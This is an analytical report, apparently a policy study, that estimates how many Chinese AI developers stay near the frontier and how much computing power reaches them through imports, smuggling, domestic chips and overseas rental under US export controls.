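At the other extreme, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models. The article names about 15 that maintain a model family, including Baidu, iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan. But some models in a company's family may be built on another developer's model. Baichuan, for example, built its medical model M2 on a Qwen model.

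### The late entrants

Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant already had large businesses before they became known for language models. Xiaomi makes phones and household devices, Meituan delivers food, and Ant runs the Alipay payment service. All three released their best-known language models after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, when Chinese companies had been unable to buy H800s legally for over a year.

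When Interconnects compiled its list in August 2025, it was unclear whether Xiaomi's MiMo models were more than research projects. Within twelve months of its launch, according to Gul, MiMo accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens processed through OpenRouter. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, when it released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. That is too late, since Brand and Lambert already described Meituan's models as regulars in their round-ups in December 2025. Ant's models have grown since August 2025, when the company was known at Interconnects for Ling Lite. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists Ant's 16 February 2026 release of Ling 2.5 1T, which has about a trillion weights.

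DeepSeek probably influenced the decisions of Ant, Xiaomi and Meituan to publish their models openly, since Brand and Lambert credit R1 and its permissive licence with persuading many Chinese labs to release their weights. It is less clear that DeepSeek led the three companies to train models at all. A team that publishes a model in spring must have started work months earlier, and Ant already had language models before R1. Xiaomi and Meituan may well have increased their spending because of DeepSeek, but the release dates alone can't establish that.

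Usage figures are also weak evidence of ability. LongCat 2.0 reached OpenRouter's top three within weeks, but a model well behind the frontier can do that with a low price or a free trial. Lambert and Brand thought Ant's and Meituan's models were very strong and probably valuable inside those companies, but had not had the same breakthrough among developers. They expected Xiaomi's next large model to be solid but less of an event than Kimi K3.

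The companies that left, 01.AI and Baichuan, were start-ups that depended on investors, while the newcomers, Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant, could pay for training out of other income. The total number of developers stayed the same, but the field shifted towards large companies.

### How far behind the newest models are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best-documented lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 52 days when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. The same method gives 130 days for DeepSeek-R1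 at its release and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other measures disagree about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46 while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12.

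One reason may be that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The choice of subjects also affected the result. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a new set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Its lag is probably longer than 93 days in science and shorter in some kinds of programming.

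Zhipu and DeepSeek are further behind. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 32 on the new index, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. GLM-5.3 was also the open model Epoch AI used for its six-to-seven-month estimate for cybersecurity. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes its successor, which Zhipu released to subscribers in November.

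Alibaba also released its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November. The model has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that the model used 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor in a demanding reasoning mode, and that the average task cost about 60% less. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) ranks Qwen4-Max 18th on the agent list of Arena, which is based on user votes, for the week of 16 to 22 November. Tencent's Hy4 appeared on that list and the web design list.

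No Chinese model made the top 20 on Arena's general list. Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1,488 points, Qwen 3.8 Max 26th, Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th and GLM-5.3 30th. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, had 1,503 points, so by this measure every Chinese developer was at least nine and a half months behind. But a long lag can correspond to a difference that users barely notice. On Arena's Elo scale, a 15-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 52% of the time, and even the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, would beat Kimi K3 in only about 56% of votes.

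Lags in months can also mislead because they are sensitive to small differences in score. In Epoch AI's scores from April 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which put it eight months behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.16, just above GPT-5, so its lag is measured against later models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Qwen 3.6 Max, scored clearly higher. The 0.22-point difference between the two Chinese models could therefore change the lag by up to three months, even though Epoch's margins of error are several points wide. Average lags are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

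MiniMax is close to the twelve-month cutoff. Its M3 scored one point above Kimi K2.6 in June, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's level by 18 November 2025. If MiniMax has released nothing better since, it was roughly twelve and a half months behind in early December 2026. Brand expected a much larger MiniMax model by the end of the year.

ByteDance is the hardest to place. It is best known abroad for Seedance, which Gul ranks among the most capable video generators, but skill at video is weak evidence of how good a company's language models are. Outside testers also give ByteDance less attention. The comparison chart in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* showed seven Chinese developers by default, but not ByteDance or Tencent. Given ByteDance's research record and resources, its best language model is unlikely to be more than a year behind, but no public score as good as Moonshot's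 confirms this.

### How the count depends on the limit

The evidence supports the following counts for early December 2026.

| Maximum lag | Developers inside the limit | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | None | Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Six months | Moonshot | Alibaba, Zhipu |
| Twelve months | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu | Ant, Baidu, ByteDance, Meituan, MiniMax, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi |

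Moonshot missed the three-month limit by two days, by Raschka's figures, but would have met it easily in November. A count this strict depends mainly on which developer released a model most recently. Alibaba could also qualify if Qwen4-Max is as good as the company claims.

If a frontier developer can be at most six months behind, only Moonshot clearly qualifies, and only because of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A developer that had only matched Kimi K3 by December would therefore have been more than seven months behind. Even Moonshot might not qualify on private tests. If they add about four months to its lag, as the analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests, the lag rises from three months to seven.

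The twelve-month limit gives a range of four to twelve developers. GLM-5.2 was 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 in June, which puts Zhipu well within the limit, and DeepSeek's latest model matches GLM-5.3. The case for including Alibaba rests on user votes and the short time since its last release. Of the eight possible additions, Tencent and ByteDance seem more likely than not to qualify, MiniMax has about an even chance, and one or two of the other five may qualify. That makes about eight in all. Lambert and Brand reached a similar number in July, but their list includes Xiaomi, Ant and Meituan and leaves out Tencent and ByteDance.

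The choice of limit can affect which account of the controls looks right. With a six-month limit, China appears to have one frontier developer, as the narrowing hypothesis would predict, but with a twelve-month limit it appears to have a broad field that has not shrunk since 2023. Someone concerned with the most dangerous capabilities might prefer the shorter limit, but the longer one makes more sense for counting the organisations that a safety agreement would have to cover.

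### Whether the developers are really separate

Moonshot's reuse of DeepSeek-V3's design for Kimi K2 is a weak reason to count Moonshot and DeepSeek as one developer. Moonshot had already trained K1 and K1.5, and it has since overtaken DeepSeek, leading by 14 points on the October index, which copying a published design can't explain. Using the design saved Moonshot some experiments, as it could have for any other company that read the paper.

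The dispute over Huawei's Pangu is more serious because it concerns the model's weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It measured how much the attention weights varied within each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. The group concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying a trained model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training it further. Huawei denied this, saying it had developed and trained the model on its own Ascend chips and had not continued the training of another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code. Interconnects mentions the accusation in its ranking.

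The correlation is suggestive but not proof, because models with similar designs and training methods may develop similar patterns across their layers without sharing any weights. The test therefore needs a good sample of unrelated models for comparison. Huawei could settle much of the question by letting an outsider examine its training records and early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

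If the accusation is true, Pangu Pro MoE derives from an Alibaba model. Huawei would still have its earlier models, which it began publishing in 2021. The count of frontier developers would not change, because Huawei isn't among the four clear cases or the eight possible ones. Interconnects describes Huawei's releases mainly as demonstrations of its chips, and whether the accusation is true matters more for judging what those chips can train.

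Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, and Interconnects describes Alibaba as a lead investor in Moonshot. Each company trains its own models, so the models are still technically separate, but these ties could matter if Alibaba had to decide which of the three companies gets scarce chips.

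## How much computing power reaches Chinese developers

By the most detailed public estimate, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e in early 2026, roughly 1.6 times what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, calculated this figure by adding up chips that arrive by four routes.

| Route | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
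|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Zakaria has the most confidence in the figure for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies whose filings give a good idea of their sales to China. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the first controls, then about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year those were legal. Together these chips equal only about 217,000 H100e. Nearly all the rest of the legal total is H20s.

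For Chinese chips, Zakaria multiplied the number of units by each chip's rated speed. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the result. The unit numbers are fairly reliable, but the useful total may be well below 904,000 if the chips perform below their ratings.

Nobody publishes sales figures for smuggled or rented chips, so Zakaria estimated both with Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results are sensitive to news. After American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

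The low and high ends of the grand total match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends. That range would be right only if all four estimates were too high or too low together. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range should be more like 2.2 to 4 million. But this narrower range assumes that the four ranges are sound, and ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is within an order of magnitude of the truth.

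### A check from the demand side

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how many chips China's AI workloads need. The two compared results only after both had finished. Corvino's total was also about 2.8 million H100e, which ChinaTalk took as a sign that the estimates might be roughly correct.

Corvino estimated that serving users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment, across chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance. Chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, so he divided by 55%, which gives a total of about 431,000 H100e.

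For training, he took the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half, because he suspects Chinese labs of understating their use. He then assumed a number of runs each year for five large companies, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-linked bodies, and added video, image and self-driving models. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% use, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Serving and training together need at least 558,000 H100e.

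In the last step, Corvino assumed that only 20% of the AI chips China has acquired are in use, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gave him 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million. He considers that whole span plausible, and almost all of it lies within or just above Zakaria's range, so the agreement between their estimates is weak evidence for either one.

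The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs. About 237,000 chips are serving requests at a given moment, and an average of 34,000 are training over the year. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, which is half the published total and below the bottom of Zakaria's range. Corvino's and Zakaria's totals also may not cover the same chips, because Corvino describes his as chips that China has installed, while more than a third of Zakaria's are abroad.

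The figure of 128,000 for training is probably too low. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and Chinese developers have since trained much larger models. Corvino allows only about 50 million hours a year for research beyond production runs, but Denain and Wu's figures for Z.ai and MiniMax suggest that experiments and other development work use several times as much computing power as final runs. Developers short of chips also seem unlikely to leave their best clusters without training work for eight months of the year. Still, most of China's chips are clearly not training language models, so even an accurate national total would not show how many developers could pretrain.

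### Smuggled chips

Smuggling probably mattered little while Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a Center for a New American Security working paper (CNAS, 2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Zakaria used this figure for 2024 and counted each chip as one H100e. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, each worth less than a third of an H100. On their assumptions, the 2024 total was closer to 103,000 H100e.

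Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate than ChinaTalk's, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this flow in two ways, from evidence of chips that went missing outside China and of sales on the Chinese grey market.

The first method starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then multiplied the result by about four to account for undetected smuggling, on the assumption that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion. A detection rate of 10% would mean multiplying by ten instead. Epoch AI chose its rate partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be good guides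 to chip smuggling. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own imports, it reached a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two sets of results, which produced a narrower range than either method gave alone. That would be fully justified only if the methods were independent, but they share some of the same cases.

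About half the difference between Epoch AI's median and ChinaTalk's comes from Epoch AI's higher count of chips (466,000 against 378,000), and the other half comes from assumptions about which chips they were. Epoch AI assumed that roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which counts as more than two H100s. This seems reasonable, since the Supermicro indictment and Financial Times reporting both describe Blackwell chips.

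Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the computing power in the allegations, and neither is settled. Prosecutors have said explicitly that $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, though other parts of the indictment suggest that at least half of the full $2.5 billion worth did. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips when it audited the company in late 2025, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

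Trade records provide a partial check on estimates of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the difference may not be smuggling, because importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries where they go first. But a gap of this size makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

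Enforcement became stricter in 2026. Besides the Supermicro case, prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an Nvidia cloud partner, of running a smuggling operation, which he denies. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its list of restricted companies, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). The United States is also increasing its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and plans to have 65 a year later if Congress funds them, according to 정's *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (2026). Even 65 officers would be few for a trade worth billions of dollars, but if most chips get in through large operations like those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, stopping one could noticeably reduce the supply.

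### Chips rented abroad

If ChinaTalk's median is right, Chinese companies get more computing power by renting it abroad than by any other route. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is based on deals that journalists have reported. The upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could rent if they outbid every other customer. To calculate it, King started with the 20 million H100e that American chip designers had sold worldwide, then subtracted chips in China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and chips that cloud companies use for American frontier labs. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure.

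Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Decoder reports that the cloud company Aolani has leased servers with H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Many customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so the use of chips abroad is more than a short-term measure.

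Chinese companies can probably use chips abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data between countries. But the chips that must exchange results constantly are in the same data centre, and a delay of a fraction of a second between that building and an engineer in Beijing hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Data-centre staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies now train models abroad and do the less demanding work of serving users in China.

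The rented chips may matter more for the number of frontier developers than their 36% share suggests. Chinese developers rarely use domestic chips to pretrain large models, and the H20 is a poor training chip. Excluding domestic chips, H20s and AMD's similar MI308Xs reduces ChinaTalk's total to about 1.7 million H100e, and rented chips make up 60% of that. Their real share could be higher, because Nvidia does not service smuggled chips and it is unclear how well their owners can keep large clusters running without its help.

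This may also explain why Washington acted on overseas chip rental when it did. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. By August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links that effort to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

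Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, projected that Chinese companies' overseas computing power would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The advisory firm Hutong Research separately estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the computing power available to Chinese firms. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports both the projection and the estimate.

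IFP's starting point looks low beside ChinaTalk's estimate, which was already about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in early 2026. SemiAnalysis expected a single cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, or more than half a million H100e. Either ChinaTalk's estimate was too high or IFP's is conservative.

The projection assumed unchanged rules, so it is better read as an estimate of what the November rule puts at risk. Some effects appeared within days. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that ByteDance would have used. According to 정, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to chips abroad. A developer with a gap that long could be dropped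 from a count that allows at most twelve months between releases, even if it never stopped pretraining.

### Legal imports in 2026

The H200 licences of January 2026 could have greatly increased legal imports. Grunewald had forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The forecast covered chips that Chinese companies would own, not rented ones. A B300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the median is roughly 730,000 H100e. He expected 60% of this to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggling and from Ascend chips made illegally abroad.

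Most of the H200s did not arrive. A 60% share would have been about 440,000 chips, but Grunewald later estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by 11 November. If the rest of the forecast was right, China was on course for about 330,000 H100e, near the bottom of his range.

Beijing was largely responsible for this shortfall. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Chinese authorities withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would have provided more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers had ever bought legally from foreign companies. American controls created the shortage before 2026, but China's government prolonged it, presumably to protect demand for domestic chips. A developer that gave up pretraining in 2026 for lack of chips would therefore be ambiguous evidence for the narrowing hypothesis.

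IFP's figures suggest a much faster increase. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and projected 8.8 million a year later. In its 2026 estimate, 24% is rented abroad and 22% is smuggled, which leaves about 2.5 million for legal imports and domestic chips, compared with less than 1.4 million in ChinaTalk's estimate. Forty thousand H200s are too few to explain the difference, so IFP must have assumed far more domestic production, more imports, or both. IFP's smuggling estimate, about 1 million H100e, is consistent with Epoch AI's 660,000 plus another year of smuggling at a somewhat slower pace than in 2025.

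China depends on Nvidia for more than the 46% of its computing power given in the headline of 정's article. That figure adds the rented and smuggled shares but leaves out the legally bought H800s and H20s, which are also Nvidia chips. The Russian news site ServerNews reports that IFP expected American-designed chips to supply about 65% of the 2027 total.

### Which routes the controls closed

American officials never closed every route at once. When they cut off legal purchases in April 2025, for example, Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. Smuggling was illegal throughout, and the table shows the other three routes.

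| Date | Buying foreign chips | Making chips in China | Renting abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 closed; A800 and H800 open | Slowed by limits on American tools and expertise | Open |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 closed; H20 open | Slowed | Open |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | H20 open | Slowed further by limits on memory and foreign foundries | Open |
| April 2025 | H20 closed | Slowed | Open |
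| Summer 2025 | H20 by licence, but Beijing discouraged purchases | Slowed | Open |
| January 2026 | H200 by licence, but Beijing let few in | Slowed | Open |
| November 2026 | H200 licences remain, but Nvidia stopped shipping | Slowed further by stricter foundry rules | Large clusters need a licence |

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer with enough money could always rent better chips than it could legally import. The controls made computing power more expensive and less secure, but for four years they did not cut off the supply. This may help explain why the number of companies with their own large models held steady after 2023, even though the legal supply of training chips fell almost to zero.

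### Comparison with the United States

How far China trails depends on whether one counts the chips its companies own, the chips on its territory or the chips its companies can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, while five American companies owned over 70%. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, well above ChinaTalk's figure for all the computing power Chinese companies could use.

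The gap is smaller when measured by where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Chinese companies have access to more than that share because they also rent chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100 equivalents would be about 14% of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

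ServerNews reports that IFP found a much larger American advantage, about 16 to one, in computing power for training alone. This is plausible because many of the chips in China are better suited to serving users than to training models.

China is short mainly of chips, and much less of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, only 2.3 times as much, though this includes data centres that do no AI work. But the largest AI sites are overwhelmingly American. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) lists three Chinese sites in the top 60. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) examines a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 7% of the capacity of the world's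 largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Rhodium Group estimates that computing power installed in the United States will be six times what Chinese firms can use worldwide in 2027. Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise that to 12 times. By 2030, it estimates, the multiple could be anywhere between five and 17, depending mostly on how many chips China manages to make.

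The number of developers that China's chips can support depends on how large a frontier model has to be. Training DeepSeek-V3 took two months on about 2,000 H800s, and the H800s that Chinese customers bought legally could have supported more than 50 such runs at once. Grunewald estimated that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models of Grok 4's size at once, or roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) per model. All the H800s sold legally to China would barely be enough for one model of that size. The 1.7 million H100e of chips better suited to training could support about 14 at once, but only if their users could link them into large clusters and needed none of them to run experiments or serve customers.

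## How scarce chips could reduce the number of developers

The supply of chips limits how many frontier developers there can be. If S is the compute that Chinese companies can use, a is the share of it that goes into developing frontier models, and r is the amount that one developer needs to stay near the frontier, then there can be at most aS/r developers. The narrowing hypothesis is that export controls have reduced S so far that aS/r is below the number of companies that would otherwise be training frontier models.

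ChinaTalk estimates that China uses 128,000 H100e for training, which is less than 5% of the newsletter's estimate for all Chinese compute. This figure can serve as an estimate of aS. If each developer needs 20,000 H100e, there are enough chips for six developers (128,000 ÷ 20,000 = 6.4). If each needs 50,000, there are enough for two.

The calculation is somewhat circular. Corvino's estimate of 128,000 H100e is partly based on the assumption that 20 organisations were training language models, and it uses DeepSeek-V3 to gauge the size of a training run. The pool is therefore bound to be large enough for 20 organisations that each need 6,400 H100e or less. The calculation shows how many of them would be left if models outgrew DeepSeek-V3 and the pool stayed the same size.

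Grunewald forecast that China's chip purchases in 2026 could train about six models of Grok 4's size at once. This matches the number above by coincidence, since both the forecast's stock of chips and its requirement of about 120,000 H100e per model are roughly six times the figures used there. After the shortfall in H200s, China's purchases for the year would be enough for only two such models.

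Corvino's pool is probably too small, so the table below adds two others. One is a quarter of the 1.7 million H100e of chips well suited to training. The other is a quarter of those that would remain if Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad. A quarter is an assumed value for a, which nobody has measured.

| Training pool (H100e) | r = 20,000 | r = 50,000 | r = 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
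| 128,000 (ChinaTalk's estimate) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 425,000 (a quarter of the chips suited to training) | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| 168,000 (the same, without chips rented abroad) | 8 | 3 | 1 |

At least four Chinese developers were within twelve months of the frontier in early December 2026, so a pool of 128,000 chips and an r of 50,000 can't both be right. With the larger pool and an r of 20,000, there would have been enough chips for more developers than anyone has counted, so the national total would not have limited the number. Losing the rented chips would cut the limit by 60%. At an r of 50,000, it would fall from eight developers to three.

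### How much one developer needs

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of r. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that its pretraining took about 2.4×10²⁵ operations, based on 104 billion active weights and an assumed 35 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not published the number of tokens, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. The estimate is about seven times what DeepSeek-V3 took. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, K3's pretraining would need about 20 million hours on H800s, each of which counts as one H100e.

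Cunningham puts the final run at a fifth or less of the whole programme's compute, which fits Denain and Wu's range of roughly a tenth to a fifth. The whole programme would then take between 100 and 200 million chip-hours. If the chips are busy 80% of the time, a developer would need this long to complete it:

| Chips (H100e) | Final run is a fifth of the programme | Final run is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
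| 10,000 | 17 months | 34 months |
| 20,000 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 50,000 | 3 to 4 months | 7 months |

So a company that wants to release a new model of K3's size every seven to nine months would plausibly need 20,000 to 50,000 H100e, not counting any chips for serving customers.

The table also shows that r is not a hard cutoff. A developer with 10,000 chips could still train a K3, but it would take at least 17 months. Moonshot expects more than a year between major releases without its overseas chips, which is consistent with the table if those chips provide a little over half of its compute. If they provide much more than that, Moonshot would have to train smaller models or find other chips.

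The value of r also rises as the frontier advances. If China's training pool doubled in a year while r tripled, the limit would fall by a third even if every company had more chips. At the extreme, a Chinese developer might have to match the resources of the largest American one. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, which would mean that China could support one developer by that standard.

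Chinese developers have not needed anything like that so far. Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their costs when they listed in Hong Kong, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined. Zhipu was still within twelve months of the frontier at the end of that year. So r was less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, at least for a developer that could use compute-saving methods that others had published.

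### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats compute as one interchangeable quantity, but chips from different Chinese makers are hard to pool, even when they are all good enough for training. Cunningham explains that they use different software, communication systems and number formats, so a developer can't readily join Huawei's and Cambricon's chips in one tightly linked cluster, though it can use the chips left out of the cluster for experiments, fine-tuning or serving customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued in 2025 that the supply of Huawei's chips was "fragmented across various AI developers", and so too thinly spread for training at the largest scale.

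The value of *a* isn't fixed either. Companies choose how much of their compute to spend on research, and that choice depends partly on customer demand. Tencent said in the second quarter of 2026 that it would not resell the computing power it had reserved, although it could have made more than 30% on it. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), drawing on the company's earnings call, reports that Tencent was moving more compute to outside customers by the third quarter. Improvements in serving had left some spare capacity, and investors wanted to see revenue. However, a lower value of *a* at Tencent could mean a higher one elsewhere if the customers renting its chips are training models.

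S depends on price as well as on rules. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on what looks like an extreme case. According to financing documents, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg put at roughly 4.5 times the going rate in the United States. The servers' owner describes itself as a drone distributor and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

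If the documents are accurate, they show that scarcity can sharply raise a start-up's computing costs. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the contract covered about 256 B300s, or 590 H100e. Renting 20,000 H100e at the same price for the same period would cost about $2.2 billion, compared with about $490 million at American rates. Moonshot, which by Cunningham's account had just raised $3.5 billion, could in principle have paid that, but most start-ups could not. A small black-market contract may not be a fair guide to the price of a large one, but it does suggest that additional chips inside China were very expensive.

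The formula also doesn't account for engineers, data or willing investors, so the real number of developers can be well below the ceiling it gives.

### Why the division of chips matters

Suppose that eight developers share the 128,000 H100e. With an r of 20,000, the formula allows six developers, but an equal split gives each of the eight only 16,000, which is not enough for any of them. If the chips are split very unevenly, one or two developers may have far more than they need while the others have too few. The number of developers that stay near the frontier therefore depends on how the chips are divided as well as on the total.

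Economists often summarise a set of shares with the effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten developers with 10% each have an effective number of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1²) = 10. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the effective number falls as the largest developers take more. If eight developers have shares of 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the squared shares add up to 0.195 and the effective number is about 5.1, which means they are about as concentrated as five equal developers.

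The effective number doesn't show how many developers have enough chips, as these divisions of the same 128,000 H100e illustrate.

| Shares | Effective number | Developers with at least 20,000 | Developers with at least 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal shares | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six equal shares | 6.0 | 6 | 0 |
| 30%, 25%, 15%, 10% and four of 5% | 5.1 | 2 | 0 |
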